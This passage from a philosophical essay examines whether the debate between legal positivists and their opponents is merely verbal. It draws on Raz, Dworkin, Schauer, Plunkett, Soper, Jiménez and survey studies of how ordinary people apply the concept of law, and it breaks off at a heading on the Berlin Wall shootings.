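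The argument shows that the disagreement can have effects, but it less clearly shows that the two sides disagree about a fact. Two visitors could agree about how a country's officials treat its statutes and about which norms result, and disagree only about which of those norms to call "law". A positivist may also object that if nonpositivism were true in some country because everyone there accepted it, a social fact would have made it true. An inclusive positivist could easily accept that. Khalidi and Murphy say they are leaving inclusive positivism aside, but their argument seems to need an answer to it.

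They also come close to agreeing with Williams about the cases where the two concepts diverge. In those cases, they say, we will have to talk about something else, such as what the judge should do. They disagree with him about everything outside those cases. They think there are many true statements about what the law is, and that it would be a real loss to stop making them. They therefore reject the proposal by Lewis Kornhauser, an American legal scholar, to do without the idea of the content of the law altogether. They describe that proposal as treating the dispute as purely verbal.

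### Schauer

Schauer (2005), in *The Social Construction of the Concept of Law*, replied to the legal philosopher Julie Dickson, who had argued that the good moral effects of accepting a concept of law are no reason to think it the true one. He argued that concepts of law change over time and may differ between cultures, so it makes as much sense to ask what our concept of law ought to be as to ask what it is. He granted that moral effects are irrelevant to describing the concept we have, but thought we cannot avoid considering them when deciding which concept to have.

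Schauer (2015) returns to the idea ten years later in *The Path-Dependence of Legal Positivism*, arguing that because law is a human creation, so is the concept of it. He expresses "substantial sympathy" with a version of positivism on which a culture chooses its account of law instead of discovering it. He suggests that Hart and Fuller were already arguing this way in 1958. Each thought that people would be more willing to resist wicked orders if they adopted his concept of law. Schauer acknowledges that others read Hart differently.

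Schauer's claim is about where concepts of law come from and what people may do with them. It does not imply that positivists and their opponents disagree only about a word. The campers can pick either sense of "going round" and nothing else will change, whereas Schauer thinks the choice of a concept of law may affect how people behave. But his view suggests one way the two sides could talk past each other. If a positivist is recommending a concept and her opponent is describing the one their society already has, both may be right, so they should first say which they are doing.

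Readers may also count Schauer among the sceptics because he distrusts definitions of law. *On the Nature of the Nature of Law* (2012) questions whether the essential features of a thing explain it better than its common ones. He applied the idea to coercion in *The Force of Law* (2015). Some philosophers have argued that force cannot be essential to law, because a community of angels would need law but not force. Schauer complains that philosophers then lost interest in force, although every actual legal system relies on it. One can agree with him and still think that positivists and natural lawyers have a real disagreement.

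Instead of defining law, he asks how closely a system resembles a typical modern legal system, and calls the degree of resemblance its "lawness". This works well for international law or the rules of a football league, but it does not help with the Hospital Act. The country that passed the Act has a parliament, courts, police and an official gazette, so its system has as much lawness as any, but we still do not know whether the Act is part of its law.

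In an early piece, *A Reply* (1991), Schauer identifies a factual disagreement between Dworkin and the positivists. He distinguishes two theses that the ambiguous word "positivism" can refer to. The first denies the natural law thesis. The second is the descriptive claim that legal officials use only a limited set of their society's norms. Dworkin denies the second, with some qualifications. If he and the positivists disagree about which norms judges actually use, they can look at how judges decide cases, but a definition of "law" will not tell them the answer.

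### Who holds what

| Author | Claim | Is the dispute verbal? |
|---|---|---|
| Williams | Controversies about the meaning of "law" are unreal; he was writing about international law | Yes, wholly |
| Bowie | The chief issue is whether "law" includes a moral test in its meaning | Chiefly semantic, but there are grounds for choosing a definition |
| Nye | Each side is right about its own sense of "law" | Yes |
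| Dworkin | Whether evil law is law hardly matters if judges should not enforce it anyway | Nearly, but only about evil law |
| Dyzenhaus | A judge faces a real dilemma over unjust law, whichever way theorists describe it | No |
| Khalidi and Murphy | "Law" is ambiguous, but different concepts of law can create different legal norms | No |
| Schauer | A society's concept of law is contingent, and people can argue about what it should be | That does not follow from his claim |

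## Is there a real disagreement beneath the word?

Raz was a positivist and Dworkin was not, but each thought they were giving rival accounts of a single concept. Liam Murphy told Marshall that, on their shared approach, positivists and nonpositivists disagree only on the surface, and everybody has the same concept of law underneath. On this view, people can be wrong about what the concept contains even though they use it every day, much as a fluent speaker can misstate the rules of her own grammar. If that is right, one of the two camps has misdescribed the concept they share.

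That would make the dispute harder to dismiss, but it would not show that the dispute is more than verbal. On Chalmers's account, two people can share a concept and still disagree only about what a word means. So it matters whether Raz and Dworkin also identify something the two camps could argue about without using the word "law".

### Raz on authority

Raz starts from the idea that law necessarily claims authority. Officials tell people that they ought to do something because parliament or a court has decided it, whereas a robber only threatens them. Law's claim to authority may be false, and presumably is in the case of the Hospital Act. But Raz thinks law must at least be the kind of thing that could have authority, and he then asks what that requires.

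Suppose two farmers cannot agree who should have the water from a stream in a dry summer, and they promise to accept an arbiter's decision. Her decision can have authority over them only if they can find out what it is without reopening their argument about who ought to have the water, since otherwise they might as well not have asked her. Raz holds that the same goes for law, so people must be able to find out what the law is without moral argument, and positivism follows. *Why Legal Theory Is Political Philosophy* (Edmundson 2014) describes the claim that law could not guide people's conduct unless they could determine its content in this way as a central tenet of Raz's view.

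The argument supports only exclusive positivism, because it also rules out moral tests in a constitution. Inclusive positivists therefore have to reject one of its steps too.

Murphy expects nonpositivists to resist some step of this argument, and he notes that Raz himself presents it as partly normative, not purely conceptual. An opponent could say that officials claim an authority for law that it could never have, as astrologers claim knowledge they could never have. Or the opponent could say that Raz requires too much of authority. An arbiter who tells the farmers to share the water fairly and never to draw any at night still helps them, even though she leaves them something to argue about. A nonpositivist can think of parliament's decisions in the same way.

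This last disagreement is not verbal, because the parties can ask, without using the word "law", how far a body's decisions can guide people who need moral judgment to work out what it decided. But a Dworkinian could accept everything Raz believes about guidance and still reject positivism, because Dworkinians think the point of law is to justify the state's use of force. Raz would have to reply that the Dworkinian has misunderstood the concept they share. Raz's argument therefore assumes a shared concept and does little to show that there is one.

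### Dworkin on lawyers who disagree

Dworkin argues that there is a shared concept of law. In *Law's Empire* he claims that lawyers sometimes agree about everything that legislatures and courts have said and done, but still disagree about what the law is. If "law" worked like "bachelor", with a few tests that every competent speaker applies, lawyers who agreed about those facts would also agree about the law, except in borderline cases.

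It would be just as odd if each lawyer had his own test and so meant something different by the word. They would be like two people arguing about whether there is a bank nearby when one means a riverbank and the other means a place to withdraw money. But lawyers give reasons that their opponents take seriously, and the outcome of their arguments decides cases. Dworkin concludes that they share a concept without sharing the tests for applying it. They take part in the same practice, assume that it has a point, and argue about what it requires in light of that point.

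People seem to share the concept of justice in roughly this way. A libertarian and a socialist use very different tests to decide whether a tax is just, but few people would say that they mean different things by "just".

A positivist can question whether lawyers really have the disagreements Dworkin describes. Murphy's reading of *Riggs v. Palmer* suggests that judges may only be arguing about how to decide the case. But this can't explain all such disagreements. Two law professors could have disagreed in 1995 about whether New York's constitution already entitled same-sex couples to marry, even though neither was deciding a case.

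The comparison with justice is less secure. If the libertarian and the socialist agree that a tax is unjust, they agree on a reason to abolish it, whatever tests of justice they used. People who agree that the Hospital Act is law may agree on much less. Something else must explain why they are discussing the same subject, and Edmundson's account of truisms about law may help. Most people accept that legislatures pass laws, that laws often vary from place to place, and that the state can punish people for disobeying them. Some truisms are evaluative, such as that a law, unlike a kitchen table, can be unfair, and that people ought to obey the law unless there is a good reason not to. Edmundson thinks a theory of law should preserve as many of these truisms as it can and explain what would make the evaluative ones true.

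If both camps accept mostly the same truisms, they are arguably talking about the same thing, namely whatever fits the truisms best. But two things may fit them about equally well. When parliament votes, it usually changes both the country's source-based norms and the rights and duties that follow from the best justification of its past decisions. Both also vary from place to place. A Dworkinian will probably say that the truism about obedience favours his account, while a positivist will point to the one about unfairness. So a positivist can still resist Dworkin's argument, as Murphy expects.

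### Why an enactment has the effect it has

Plunkett and Shapiro (2017), in *Law, Morality, and Everything Else*, acknowledge that some philosophers suspect the dispute is merely verbal, and they think a more accurate account of the field might help. They object to describing it as the study of "the nature of law" and think its task is to explain how legal thought and talk, and whatever these are distinctively about, fit into reality overall. They model this on metaethics, which tries to do the same for ethical thought and talk. Philosophers who agree that there are ethical facts can still disagree, for example, about whether those facts are continuous with what the natural and social sciences study.

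They use "about" in a deliberately weak sense, in which "Santa Claus lives at the North Pole" is about Santa Claus, so nobody has to assume at the outset that the word "law" refers to anything in the world. Within this project, the core of the debate over positivism is about grounding, or which facts hold in virtue of which others. The question is whether facts about what the law is hold in virtue of social facts alone.

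By itself, this doesn't answer the sceptic. If the parties stop using the word "law", they can no longer speak of "facts about what the law is". They can only say that facts about source-based norms depend on social facts, and that facts about the best justification of past decisions depend on both social and moral facts. Both camps can accept both statements. The parallel with metaethics is weakest here. If "ought" is a bedrock concept, philosophers cannot resolve their dispute by replacing it with two labelled substitutes, but "law" is probably not bedrock.

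In "How Facts Make Law" (2004), Mark Greenberg, a critic of positivism, asks the narrower question of why a given enactment has one effect on the law and not another, and this question survives the test better. Suppose an older statute obliges every hospital to treat anyone whose life is in danger, and the newer Hospital Act does not mention it. Parliament has removed the duty to treat the man with the burst appendix if the literal words of the newer statute prevail, but not if it can remove such a protection only by saying so. Both answers start from the same votes and the same words, so something else must make one of them correct.

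Another statute on how to read statutes would only postpone the problem, since one could ask why *its* words have the effect they do. A positivist can say that judges and other officials have a settled way of reading statutes, and that this practice makes it correct. (Plunkett titled a 2012 article "A Positivist Route for Explaining How Facts Make Law".) Her opponent can reply that the practice is just one more social fact, and that she still has to explain why it should count. He may think that a statute's words count because people deserve fair warning, or because an elected parliament deserves deference, and these are moral reasons.

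Murphy reports that Dworkin eventually accepted this view in full, holding in his last writings on the topic that social facts do not determine any part of the law's content unless there is a moral reason why they should. Murphy thinks this position denies that law is a normative order distinct from morality, and he rejects it.

The parties can avoid the word "law" by asking Greenberg's question about rules in general. Can facts about what people do and accept settle what their rules require, or are moral facts always needed too? In chess, social facts seem to be enough. Bishops move diagonally because players accept that they do, and nobody needs a moral argument to find this out. A positivist can then ask why parliament's rules should be any different. An opponent who insists that no social practice could settle what a statute requires really disagrees with her, though chess is an awkward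 example for him. If he concedes that social practice can settle this but still won't call the result "law", they are arguing about the word again, at least until he says more.

### What people call law

Philosophers on both sides have appealed to ordinary speech. Raz argued that natural law theory must be wrong because it denies that racially discriminatory statutes are law, and so fails to explain "our ordinary concept of law". According to a review on Jotwell, where legal scholars recommend recent work, people usually assume that positivism is the more intuitive view but rarely say on what basis. Researchers have begun to investigate this only in the past few years.

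Donelson and Hannikainen (2020), in *Fuller and the Folk*, surveyed 242 American adults online about eight procedural principles that Fuller thought law must satisfy, such as that rules be public, intelligible and consistent with one another. One group said whether actual law satisfies the principles. Another imagined newly discovered "Faraway nations" and said whether law there could violate them. On average, people endorsed the principles 50% of the time as descriptions of actual law, but 58% of the time as things that law could not lack. This is paradoxical, since actual law must have whatever law could not lack. When a third group answered both questions side by side, the pattern reversed, with 58% for actual law and 48% for what law could not lack.

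In another task, 104 people judged both the principles in the abstract and particular violations, such as a pair of bills that forbade driving above 80 kilometres an hour and below 85 on the same highway. They endorsed the principles 67% of the time in the abstract, but denied that a particular violation was truly a law only 21% of the time. Legal training did not remove the paradox. Among 73 members of American bar associations, endorsement was 47% for actual law and 67% for the Faraway nations. *Are There Cross-Cultural Legal Principles?* (Hannikainen et al., 2021) reports the same paradox among 3,054 people in 11 countries, who said both that such laws cannot exist and that they do.

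In *The Folk Concept of Law*, Flanagan and Hannikainen (2020) asked whether people count wicked statutes as law. They described an invented country, Figuria, whose constitution does not mention individual rights and whose legislature had passed a statute such as a ban on interracial marriage or a requirement to sterilise people with below-average IQs. In two studies, 390 students at Maynooth University in Ireland rated whether there was a sense in which the statute was law, and whether it was ultimately "not truly a law". In a third study, 300 online participants, half from the political left and half from the right, judged statutes that were merely divisive, such as those criminalising or decriminalising assisted suicide.

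In *Lawful, but Not Really*, Flanagan and de Almeida (2024) asked 390 online participants whether conduct in Figuria that no statute forbade was lawful. Some read about wicked conduct, such as a man's sexual violence against his wife, and others about harmless conduct, such as driving on a licence more than a year old. They could answer yes, no, or that the conduct was lawful in a sense but ultimately not lawful at all.

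| Answer | Wicked statutes (Flanagan and Hannikainen) | Divisive statutes (Flanagan and Hannikainen) | Wicked conduct that no statute forbids (Flanagan and de Almeida) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, or lawful | 26% | 57% | 55% |
| In one sense yes, but not truly | 30% | 23% | 36% |
| Not law, or not lawful, at all | 35% | 12% | about 9% |
| Unclassifiable | 10% | 8% | not an option |

For harmless conduct, 84% of the answers were "lawful". Answers about wicked conduct were mixed, and it made no difference whether the legislature had recently lifted a ban on it or had never imposed one. That is surprising, because hardly any modern natural law theorist thinks that conduct can be illegal just because it is wicked. Flanagan and de Almeida trace the idea to Cicero.

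These results count against the view that ordinary people are obviously positivists, but the percentages need some care. Asking people what it "really means" to be a law seems to make some of them doubt that anything is one. When asked whether innocent statutes, such as one requiring a theory exam for a driving licence, were "not truly" laws, the students barely leaned towards disagreeing, with an average rating of 3.74 on a scale from 1 to 7. In a second study by Flanagan and de Almeida, with 299 people, 46% of the answers about unobjectionable statutes, such as one setting speed limits of 25 and 75 miles an hour, denied that they were laws in at least some sense. Flanagan and de Almeida suggest that participants may have suspected a trick question. This problem doesn't undermine the comparison between wicked and innocent cases, since everyone saw the same wording, but the share of natural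 lawyers in the population is probably smaller than the raw figures suggest.

Participants may also have judged Figuria by the standards of their own countries, where courts can often strike down statutes that violate basic rights. An inclusive positivist would readily accept that explanation. Flanagan and de Almeida tried to keep participants from doing this by naming Figuria in each possible answer, but it is hard to know how well this worked.

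### One concept, two concepts, or one with two sides

Donelson and Hannikainen doubt that people have a single, stable concept of law. They think people may use a natural law concept when reasoning abstractly and a positivist one when considering particular cases. If so, philosophers in the two camps might each be developing one of two concepts that everyone uses, and the sceptic would have a good explanation of why they never convince each other.

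Flanagan and Hannikainen instead find a "unified, albeit skeletal" concept, on which wickedness makes a rule less fully a law. That seems to overstate how unified the students' views were. About a quarter did not treat the wicked statutes as any less law, and the rest were split between those who thought the statutes were law in a sense and those who thought they were not law at all. These last two groups both reject positivism but disagree about whether a judge who applied the Hospital Act would be applying law in any sense.

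A third possibility is that "law" expresses one concept with two sides. Psychologists call such concepts dual character concepts, and their standard example is "scientist". Someone who runs experiments for a living but doesn't care what they show is a scientist in one sense, though many people would say she is not truly a scientist. A police officer who is deeply committed to finding out about the natural world, on the other hand, may be a true scientist. This differs from ordinary ambiguity because saying that someone is not truly a scientist weakens her claim to be one, whereas a savings bank is no less a bank because it isn't the side of a river. "Not truly a law" seems to work like "not truly a scientist".

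This would also remove the paradox about Fuller's principles, because people could consistently think that some actual laws are unintelligible or contradictory and that no *true* law could be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* (2025), a plurality of participants in Flanagan and Hannikainen's work gave this kind of answer about unjust statutes. That was true in their first study, but only narrowly. Across the two studies of wicked statutes, more people flatly denied that the statutes were law than gave this answer.

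The same entry reports that some theorists think "law" is simply ambiguous, and that others, including Plunkett, doubt that dual character concepts explain anything that existing theories of language cannot. No experiment seems to have settled the matter. Flanagan and de Almeida say they tested the content of people's concept, or concepts, of law, and that a further study would have to test whether there is only one. In their first study, 41% of the participants who judged wicked conduct called it lawful in every scenario, 23% always chose the mixed answer, and almost a third changed their answer between scenarios.

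If the two-sided account is right, it helps theorists like Finnis and Mark C. Murphy, who call the Hospital Act defective law, more than it helps filter theorists. A positivist can also accept that the word has a second, evaluative side if she presents her theory as an account of the first side.

### What usage can prove

Flanagan and Hannikainen argue that anyone whose theory departs from the ordinary concept of law has to explain how so many people came to misunderstand a familiar institution. They think this burden now falls on positivists, though they allow that positivism may have compensating virtues. Their argument is reasonable against philosophers who appeal to what everyone would say. Raz, for instance, claimed that "all" would recognise a legal system in a society of angels who needed no sanctions. When researchers put the example to laypeople, 59% agreed with him and 35% did not,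 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

A survey of usage helps much less to show that the dispute is about more than a word. It can establish whether people call the Hospital Act "law". If the parties disagreed only about that, the survey might settle their argument, but only because the argument was verbal, like the campers' argument about "going round". If they disagreed about something else, such as whether social facts can settle what a rule requires, most people could be wrong about it, as they once were about whether whales are fish.

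The experiments on wicked statutes also bear mainly on the moral filter. Studies of how people apply ordinary rules, which the same encyclopedia entry reviews, are more relevant to the moral reading. Researchers asked people whether various acts would violate a rule against vehicles in a park. Some acts violated only the rule's text, such as mounting a working truck on a pedestal as a monument. Others violated only its purpose of keeping visitors safe, such as walking through the park swinging a chainsaw. Both text and purpose affected people's answers, though text had more influence overall. Purposes had much more influence when they were morally good than when they were bad.

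So moral considerations do affect what people think a rule requires, as Dworkin would expect. A positivist can treat this as a social fact about how people read rules, and if officials read statutes this way too, that fact may help determine what the statutes require. But lawyers relied on the text more than laypeople did, and laypeople moved towards it when researchers paid them to coordinate their answers. Raz would have expected that, since a rule does little to help people coordinate if they must first debate what it requires.

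## If the meaning of "law" is open, what should decide it?

Plunkett thinks positivists and their opponents may have good reason to keep arguing even if they notice that they mean different things by "law". In his view, philosophers who argue about positivism sometimes do use the word for different things, and positivism may be true of one of these things and false of the other. Both sides would then be saying something true, but they could still disagree about which thing the word should stand for. Plunkett calls this a question in conceptual ethics. He thinks people often argue about such questions without saying so, by using the word in the way they favour.

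### Arguing by using a word

Plunkett and Sundell (2014), in *Antipositivist Arguments from Legal Thought and Talk*, explain how this works with a story about a philosophy department. Don, who has just arrived, asks who there has written a book. Peggy tells him that Adam has, but Betty and Charlie have not. If Don knows that "book" means a monograph of at least 100 pages, he learns something about his colleagues. But suppose he already knows that Adam published a monograph of 124 pages, Betty an essay of 78 pages and Charlie a collection of articles. He wants to know what counts as a book when the department awards tenure. From the same answer, he now learns how the department uses the word, for instance that a collection of articles doesn't count. If another colleague objects that Charlie's collection does count, he and Peggy disagree about how the department uses "book", and the chair can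 tell them who is right.

Years later, Don and Peggy are rewriting the tenure rules. They agree that anyone who has written a book should get tenure, but they haven't settled what counts as a book. One says Charlie wrote a book, and the other says he didn't. They both know exactly what Charlie published, and this time the chair has no established meaning to report. Each is using the word "book" to argue for what it should mean. Plunkett and Sundell call this kind of dispute a metalinguistic negotiation.

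Imagine a woman and a man writing a civics textbook for schools in the country that passed the Hospital Act. She is a positivist and says the Act is law, but he accepts the moral filter and says it isn't. They agree about how parliament voted, what the police do and how wicked the Act is. If she uses "law" to mean law-1, which needs only the right source, and he uses it to mean law-2, which leaves out the worst enactments, then what each of them literally says is true. They have not contradicted each other, even though his sentence looks like a denial of hers.

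Their proposals do conflict. She wants the textbook to call the Act "law", perhaps so that pupils learn that their own parliament can make persecution the law. He wants it not to, perhaps because he expects pupils to hear "it's the law" as a reason to go along. Distinguishing the two senses of "law" would bring them no closer to agreeing about the chapter, whereas James's campers had nothing left to argue about once they had distinguished the two senses of "round". This is why Plunkett denies that such a dispute is merely verbal. The word "law" has connotations in courtrooms, politics and social science, so people have reason to care what it means there. He adds that such proposals often reflect deeper disagreements about how to live and what kind of institutions should govern us.

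A sceptic could accept nearly all of this. Chalmers does not count a disagreement about how to use the barred word as part of the original dispute, so by his test the textbook authors' dispute is verbal, though it may matter a good deal. He and Plunkett seem to differ mainly over what to call "merely verbal". Deeper disagreements are more interesting, but the parties do not always have them. The two authors might share their politics and all their aims for the pupils, and differ only in their guesses about how fourteen-year-olds will react to a word.

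### Do lawyers and philosophers really argue like this?

In the 2014 paper, Plunkett and Sundell defend positivism by applying their idea to lawyers' arguments. Lawyers often appeal to fairness or equality when they argue about what the law is, which suggests that moral facts help to determine it. A positivist can answer that not everything lawyers say in court is about existing law. Two lawyers who disagree about whether a policy respects "equality", for example, may be negotiating what the word should mean for the court's purposes. If nothing had already settled that meaning, a positivist can say that the lawyers are helping to make new law.

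Many lawyers think they are arguing about existing law, so the account implies that they misunderstand what they are doing. Plunkett and Sundell reply that practitioners in any field, including scientists, are often bad at describing their own practice. But they accept that this reply isn't enough. Linguists and philosophers of language count it against a theory if it attributes widespread error to speakers, and a theorist should also explain why people make this particular mistake. Plunkett and Sundell also recognize that positivists have an awkward incentive to attribute more error to lawyers, since doing so lets them explain away more of lawyers' moral talk.

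Plunkett and Sundell's examples suggest part of the reason people are wrong about which kind of argument they are having. Someone might say "He never wrote a book" in an ordinary argument about Charlie's publications or while negotiating the tenure rules, so the speaker can't tell from the words which argument she is having. Plunkett and Sundell expect people to keep making this mistake even after hearing the correct account. That may well be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, since a lawyer who rejects their description of her argument is doing what they predict.

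A Jotwell review of the 2014 paper criticizes it for offering no legal cases that fit the description. Another Jotwell review takes a familiar type of example from earlier work by the paper's authors. Two people may know perfectly well what a riding lawn mower is like and still disagree about whether it is a "vehicle". This makes it plausible that lawyers sometimes negotiate the meaning of a word in a statute. They may also do this with the vocabulary of interpretation, such as "plain", "meaning" or "holding", even if they rarely do it with moral words. But none of these examples is about the word "law".

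A Dworkinian can also object that the same-sex couples who wanted to marry in New York in 1995 claimed to have that right already, and did not ask a court to give "equal protection" a new meaning. If their lawyers were really negotiating over what the phrase should mean, the couples were asking for a favour, and had they won, the state would have lost for breaking a rule that did not exist when it turned them away. A positivist can reply that this happens in hard cases whether or not anyone admits it. That reply is consistent, but it assumes the positivist view of hard cases, so it should not persuade anyone who doubts that view.

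The claim that speakers tacitly negotiate how to use "law" is less plausible for legal philosophers than for lawyers. A busy barrister might misdescribe what she is doing, but Raz and Dworkin thought about law for decades, and each believed he was describing it, not recommending a use for the word. Plunkett claims only that philosophers *sometimes* negotiate in this way, which is easier to believe. We can also ask what "law" should mean without supposing that anyone has been tacitly arguing about it. Plunkett moves in this direction in *Legal Interpretation, Conceptual Ethics, and Alternative Legal Concepts* (2023), where he discusses an approach to interpretation that is less tied to existing legal practice.

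### Choosing a meaning for its effects

Each textbook author argued from the effects on pupils. Positivists have used such arguments since Bentham, who thought that Blackstone's way of mixing law with morality encouraged some people to ignore statutes they thought wrong, on the ground that these were not law, and others to assume that a statute must be as it should be because it was law. Hart repeated both warnings in 1958. Hans Kelsen, the Austrian positivist, likewise suspected that people who identify law with justice tend to justify whatever social order they live under.

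The Scottish philosopher Neil MacCormick stated the worry about complacency most explicitly in 1985. He argued that governments will always try to exploit the idea of law, and that if people believe nothing is law unless it has passed a moral test, government enactments will acquire a moral aura they may not deserve. He thought people who see law as merely what the state has laid down will find it easier to leave the last word to their own consciences.

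Liam Murphy defended an argument of this kind in papers from 2001 and 2005. He thought the concept of law was unsettled enough to leave room for choice, and that the danger of complacency was a reason to choose positivism. In *Better to See Law This Way*, Murphy (2008) changes his mind about what such arguments can achieve. He still finds Hart's ethical case for positivism compelling, but thinks much of Fuller's reply makes an equally compelling case for seeing law another way. These arguments help explain why philosophers care so much about which side wins, but he concludes that they have no chance of changing the social world so that either view becomes true.

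An argument from good effects is an obviously flawed way to show what law is, because something may not exist even though it would be good if it did. Law seems to be an exception. On the view that Murphy later defended with Khalidi, positivism would be true if everyone came to see law as positivists do. The good effects of adopting positivism could therefore make it true indirectly, if they persuaded everyone to adopt it. Murphy argued in 2008 that this won't happen. Even if concepts of law are as contingent as Schauer thinks, a few philosophers won't get millions of people to use an everyday word differently by telling them that it would do them good.

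### Soper's doubts

Philip Soper doubts that there are any such effects. He defends the moral filter, but he does not claim that it makes people behave better. In *Choosing a Legal Theory on Moral Grounds*, Soper (1986) argues that neither theory has a moral advantage. He imagines two citizens: "Gandhi", who checks every official demand against his conscience before deciding what to do, and "Eichmann", who complies with every demand without thinking. If the whole country converts from positivism to natural law, both will behave as before. People can learn to think for themselves, but they learn it from arguments about moral responsibility and the fallibility of governments, which both camps accept.

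Soper knows that most people are somewhere between the two. He asks us to imagine the United States Supreme Court upholding a military draft. In one version, it interprets the statute and says it takes no view on whether the statute is just. In the other, it adds that the draft is fair enough to satisfy the Constitution. The second judgment may well discourage more people from making up their own minds. Soper admits that this has some force, but he attributes the effect to a prestigious institution telling people that the draft is fair. A positivist country can also give its courts the job of judging fairness.

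He answers Fuller in the same way. Fuller thought that a judge with evil aims would rather say "law is law" than defend his decision in moral terms, and that positivism let him do so. But a government that accepts the moral filter can reserve questions of justice for the legislature, and its judges can then avoid moral argument just as easily. A positivist government can order its judges to test every statute for justice, or even make legislators publish a moral defence of each bill. Any freedom that a good judge in a bad society had to act on her moral views would also extend to her bigoted colleagues.

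Soper denies that the debate is verbal, although he says that what we call official directives matters no more, in practice, than what we call the new moons of Uranus. Officials warn people that they will suffer if they disobey, but they also claim that people ought to obey, often even when the officials have misjudged what is just. This claim connects "law" with "obligation" and "authority", so we can't choose a meaning for "law" without affecting those words too. Soper thinks legal theory has to ask whether the officials' claim is true, regardless of whether believing it would do people good.

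One can ask, without using the word "law", whether parliament's decision gives anyone a moral reason to comply. But this question may not divide the two camps, because a positivist can answer it either way. Soper seems more convincing when he describes the problem as one of consistency. People identify law mainly by its source, and they also speak as if breaking it were morally wrong. Anyone in either camp who thinks that a source alone can never create an obligation must revise one of these habits.

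### A positivist concept for judges

Jiménez (2023), in *Legal Positivism for Legal Officials*, revives the argument from effects in a narrower form. He distinguishes the foundational concept of law, which captures what law really is, from an operative concept, which governs how people think and talk in a particular setting. For example, American doctors in the 1950s may have worked with the concept of a woman as a biologically female human being, whether or not that is what a woman really is. Jiménez argues only that judges and lawyers in today's liberal democracies should adopt positivism as their operative concept, because it would be good if they did. He doesn't infer from this that positivism is true, so he avoids the flaw in the older argument. He also thinks Murphy's pessimism about ordinary speech matters less here, because judges and lawyers belong to a profession whose habits legal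 scholars can slowly influence.

The positivism he recommends lets judges reason morally when a statute or constitution tells them to, but not as a general way of finding out what the law is. One of his four reasons is that people go to court partly because they disagree about what is right, so a court that finds the law by moral argument risks reproducing the disagreement it was meant to settle. Another is that if judges may always reason morally, whatever the statute says, elected legislators lose the power to stop them by enacting a clearer rule.

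Jiménez's third reason concerns injustice. Suppose a statute excludes same-sex couples from marriage, as New York's once did. A nonpositivist judge may find that the law lets them marry after all. Jiménez sees the appeal of this but thinks it makes the enacted law look better than it is. He thinks a positivist judge, by saying that the law excludes these couples, shows the victims exactly what needs reform. His last reason uses Dworkin's ideal of integrity against Dworkin. Dworkin wanted the state to speak with one voice, but Jiménez expects many voices if every judge works out her own principles.

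He argues that a judge who thinks nonpositivism is true could follow this advice without deceiving anyone. She might believe in natural law and also openly believe that enforcing it is not her job.

Jiménez is less successful against Soper. He replies that hardly anyone is a Gandhi or an Eichmann, and that most people want to know what the law is without treating it as the last word. But Soper had already granted that, and blamed institutions for the effects on ordinary people. Jiménez's better reply is that lawyers already believe that judges should generally apply the law. As long as judges believe this, what they count as law will probably affect what they decide. But the effect then depends on two beliefs. A judge who became a positivist and also stopped believing that she should generally apply the law might decide every case as before. Jiménez could still say that she would be more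 open about when she was relying on morality.

### What a nonpositivist can answer

Jiménez concedes that nonpositivism would be the better operative concept if four conditions held: judges were at least as likely as ordinary citizens to reach the right moral answers, people could agree on what counts as right, lawmakers were less responsive than judges to the public's moral views, and judges' own views were fairly uniform. He thinks this combination is extremely rare.

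But if most voters want the Hospital Act, parliament is perfectly responsive and the third condition fails. Jiménez's list then favours positivism just when the minority most needs a judge who disagrees with the public. (A positivist judge could still refuse to apply the Act, but Jiménez is counting on judges who seldom refuse.) He would reply that in another country the voters may be decent and the judges bigoted, and that giving judges more power does nothing to make their views correct. That is a fair point, but it is equally a reason to worry about giving parliament the last word. Mark Greenberg objects more generally that law has aims besides settling disagreements, such as improving our moral situation. Jiménez answers that people must settle their disagreements before they can achieve much else through law. This is plausible for a country close to civil war, but less so for a stable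 democracy.

The best nonpositivist answer is probably to accept most of what Jiménez says. The need to settle disputes, the authority of elected legislatures and the value of treating people consistently are all moral considerations, so on Dworkin's view they belong in the best justification of past legal decisions. If they are as weighty as Jiménez believes, a Dworkinian can conclude that clear statutes nearly always determine what the law is. The Dworkinian would then decide most cases as Jiménez wants, but still hold that moral considerations are among the grounds of law.

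This would not trouble Jiménez, who argues that even someone who accepts Dworkin's late view that law is a branch of morality could adopt a positivist operative concept for moral reasons. But if his argument works equally well whichever side is right about the nature of law, we cannot use it to decide between them.

### What evidence would help

Jiménez says that his case depends on what would actually happen if judges adopted one concept or the other, and that he would want strong evidence before giving it up. His evidence for an effect comes mostly from comparative law. He reports that American lawyers find Dworkin's account of law commonsensical while German lawyers find it bizarre, and that comparative lawyers think such background ideas help explain how legal systems differ. But the two countries also train and appoint their judges differently, and lawyers may have formed their concept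 of law by watching what their courts do.

Nazi Germany is the example people usually cite, but it supports neither side very well. Radbruch thought positivism had helped to make Germans obedient. Soper replies that Radbruch mainly changed his moral theory after the war, since he had earlier been close to a relativist or had valued legal certainty far above justice. Also, in 1935 the Nazi government told judges to punish acts that no statute covered if healthy popular feeling required it, which would not have taught them to stick to enacted rules.

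To test the claim about complacency, researchers could teach one group that wicked enactments are law and a similar group that they are not, then later compare how the groups respond to an official order that may be unjust. Both groups would have to be taught the same things about moral responsibility, because Soper would expect those lessons to determine how people respond. To test Jiménez's claims, researchers could give the same case files to judges who have different concepts of law but the same view of a judge's duty. They could then count how often judges with the same concept agree with one another and how often they depart from the statute. But deciding which departures were improvements would require the moral judgments that people disagree about.

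The surveys of Irish students and online participants do not settle any of this, because they record what people call "law", not what people do as a result. The experiments in which researchers paid laypeople to coordinate give Jiménez a little support. But the participants came to rely more on a rule's text without first having to change their concept of law, which is more or less what Soper would have predicted.

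## Does the answer change what judges, officials or citizens should do?

Soper and Jiménez argued about what would happen if people came to believe one theory of law or the other. A separate question is whether either theory, if true, gives anyone a reason to act differently. The case that neither does starts with Liam Murphy's point that a judge needs a theory of adjudication, but can usually decide a case without working out which of her reasons were already law.

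A judge can overrule a precedent without deciding whether it was ever law. When a court says it will no longer follow an old decision, it may mean that the decision was law until now, or that it was a mistake and never was law. Common lawyers have traditionally said both, and the winning party gets the same judgment either way. It is also normal for judges to rely on things outside the law, such as arithmetic when they calculate damages.

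Dworkin objected that judges must above all apply the law, so they first need to know what it is. Murphy accepts that one can build a theory of adjudication in that order, but thinks a judge can equally well start by asking how to decide the case in front of her. She might, for instance, follow the clear words of a recent statute unless the result would be monstrous. She could then acquit the doctor who operated in defiance of the Hospital Act without deciding whether the Act was law.

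This works as long as nothing in her instructions mentions what the law was at some earlier time. Sometimes something does.

### The shootings at the Berlin Wall

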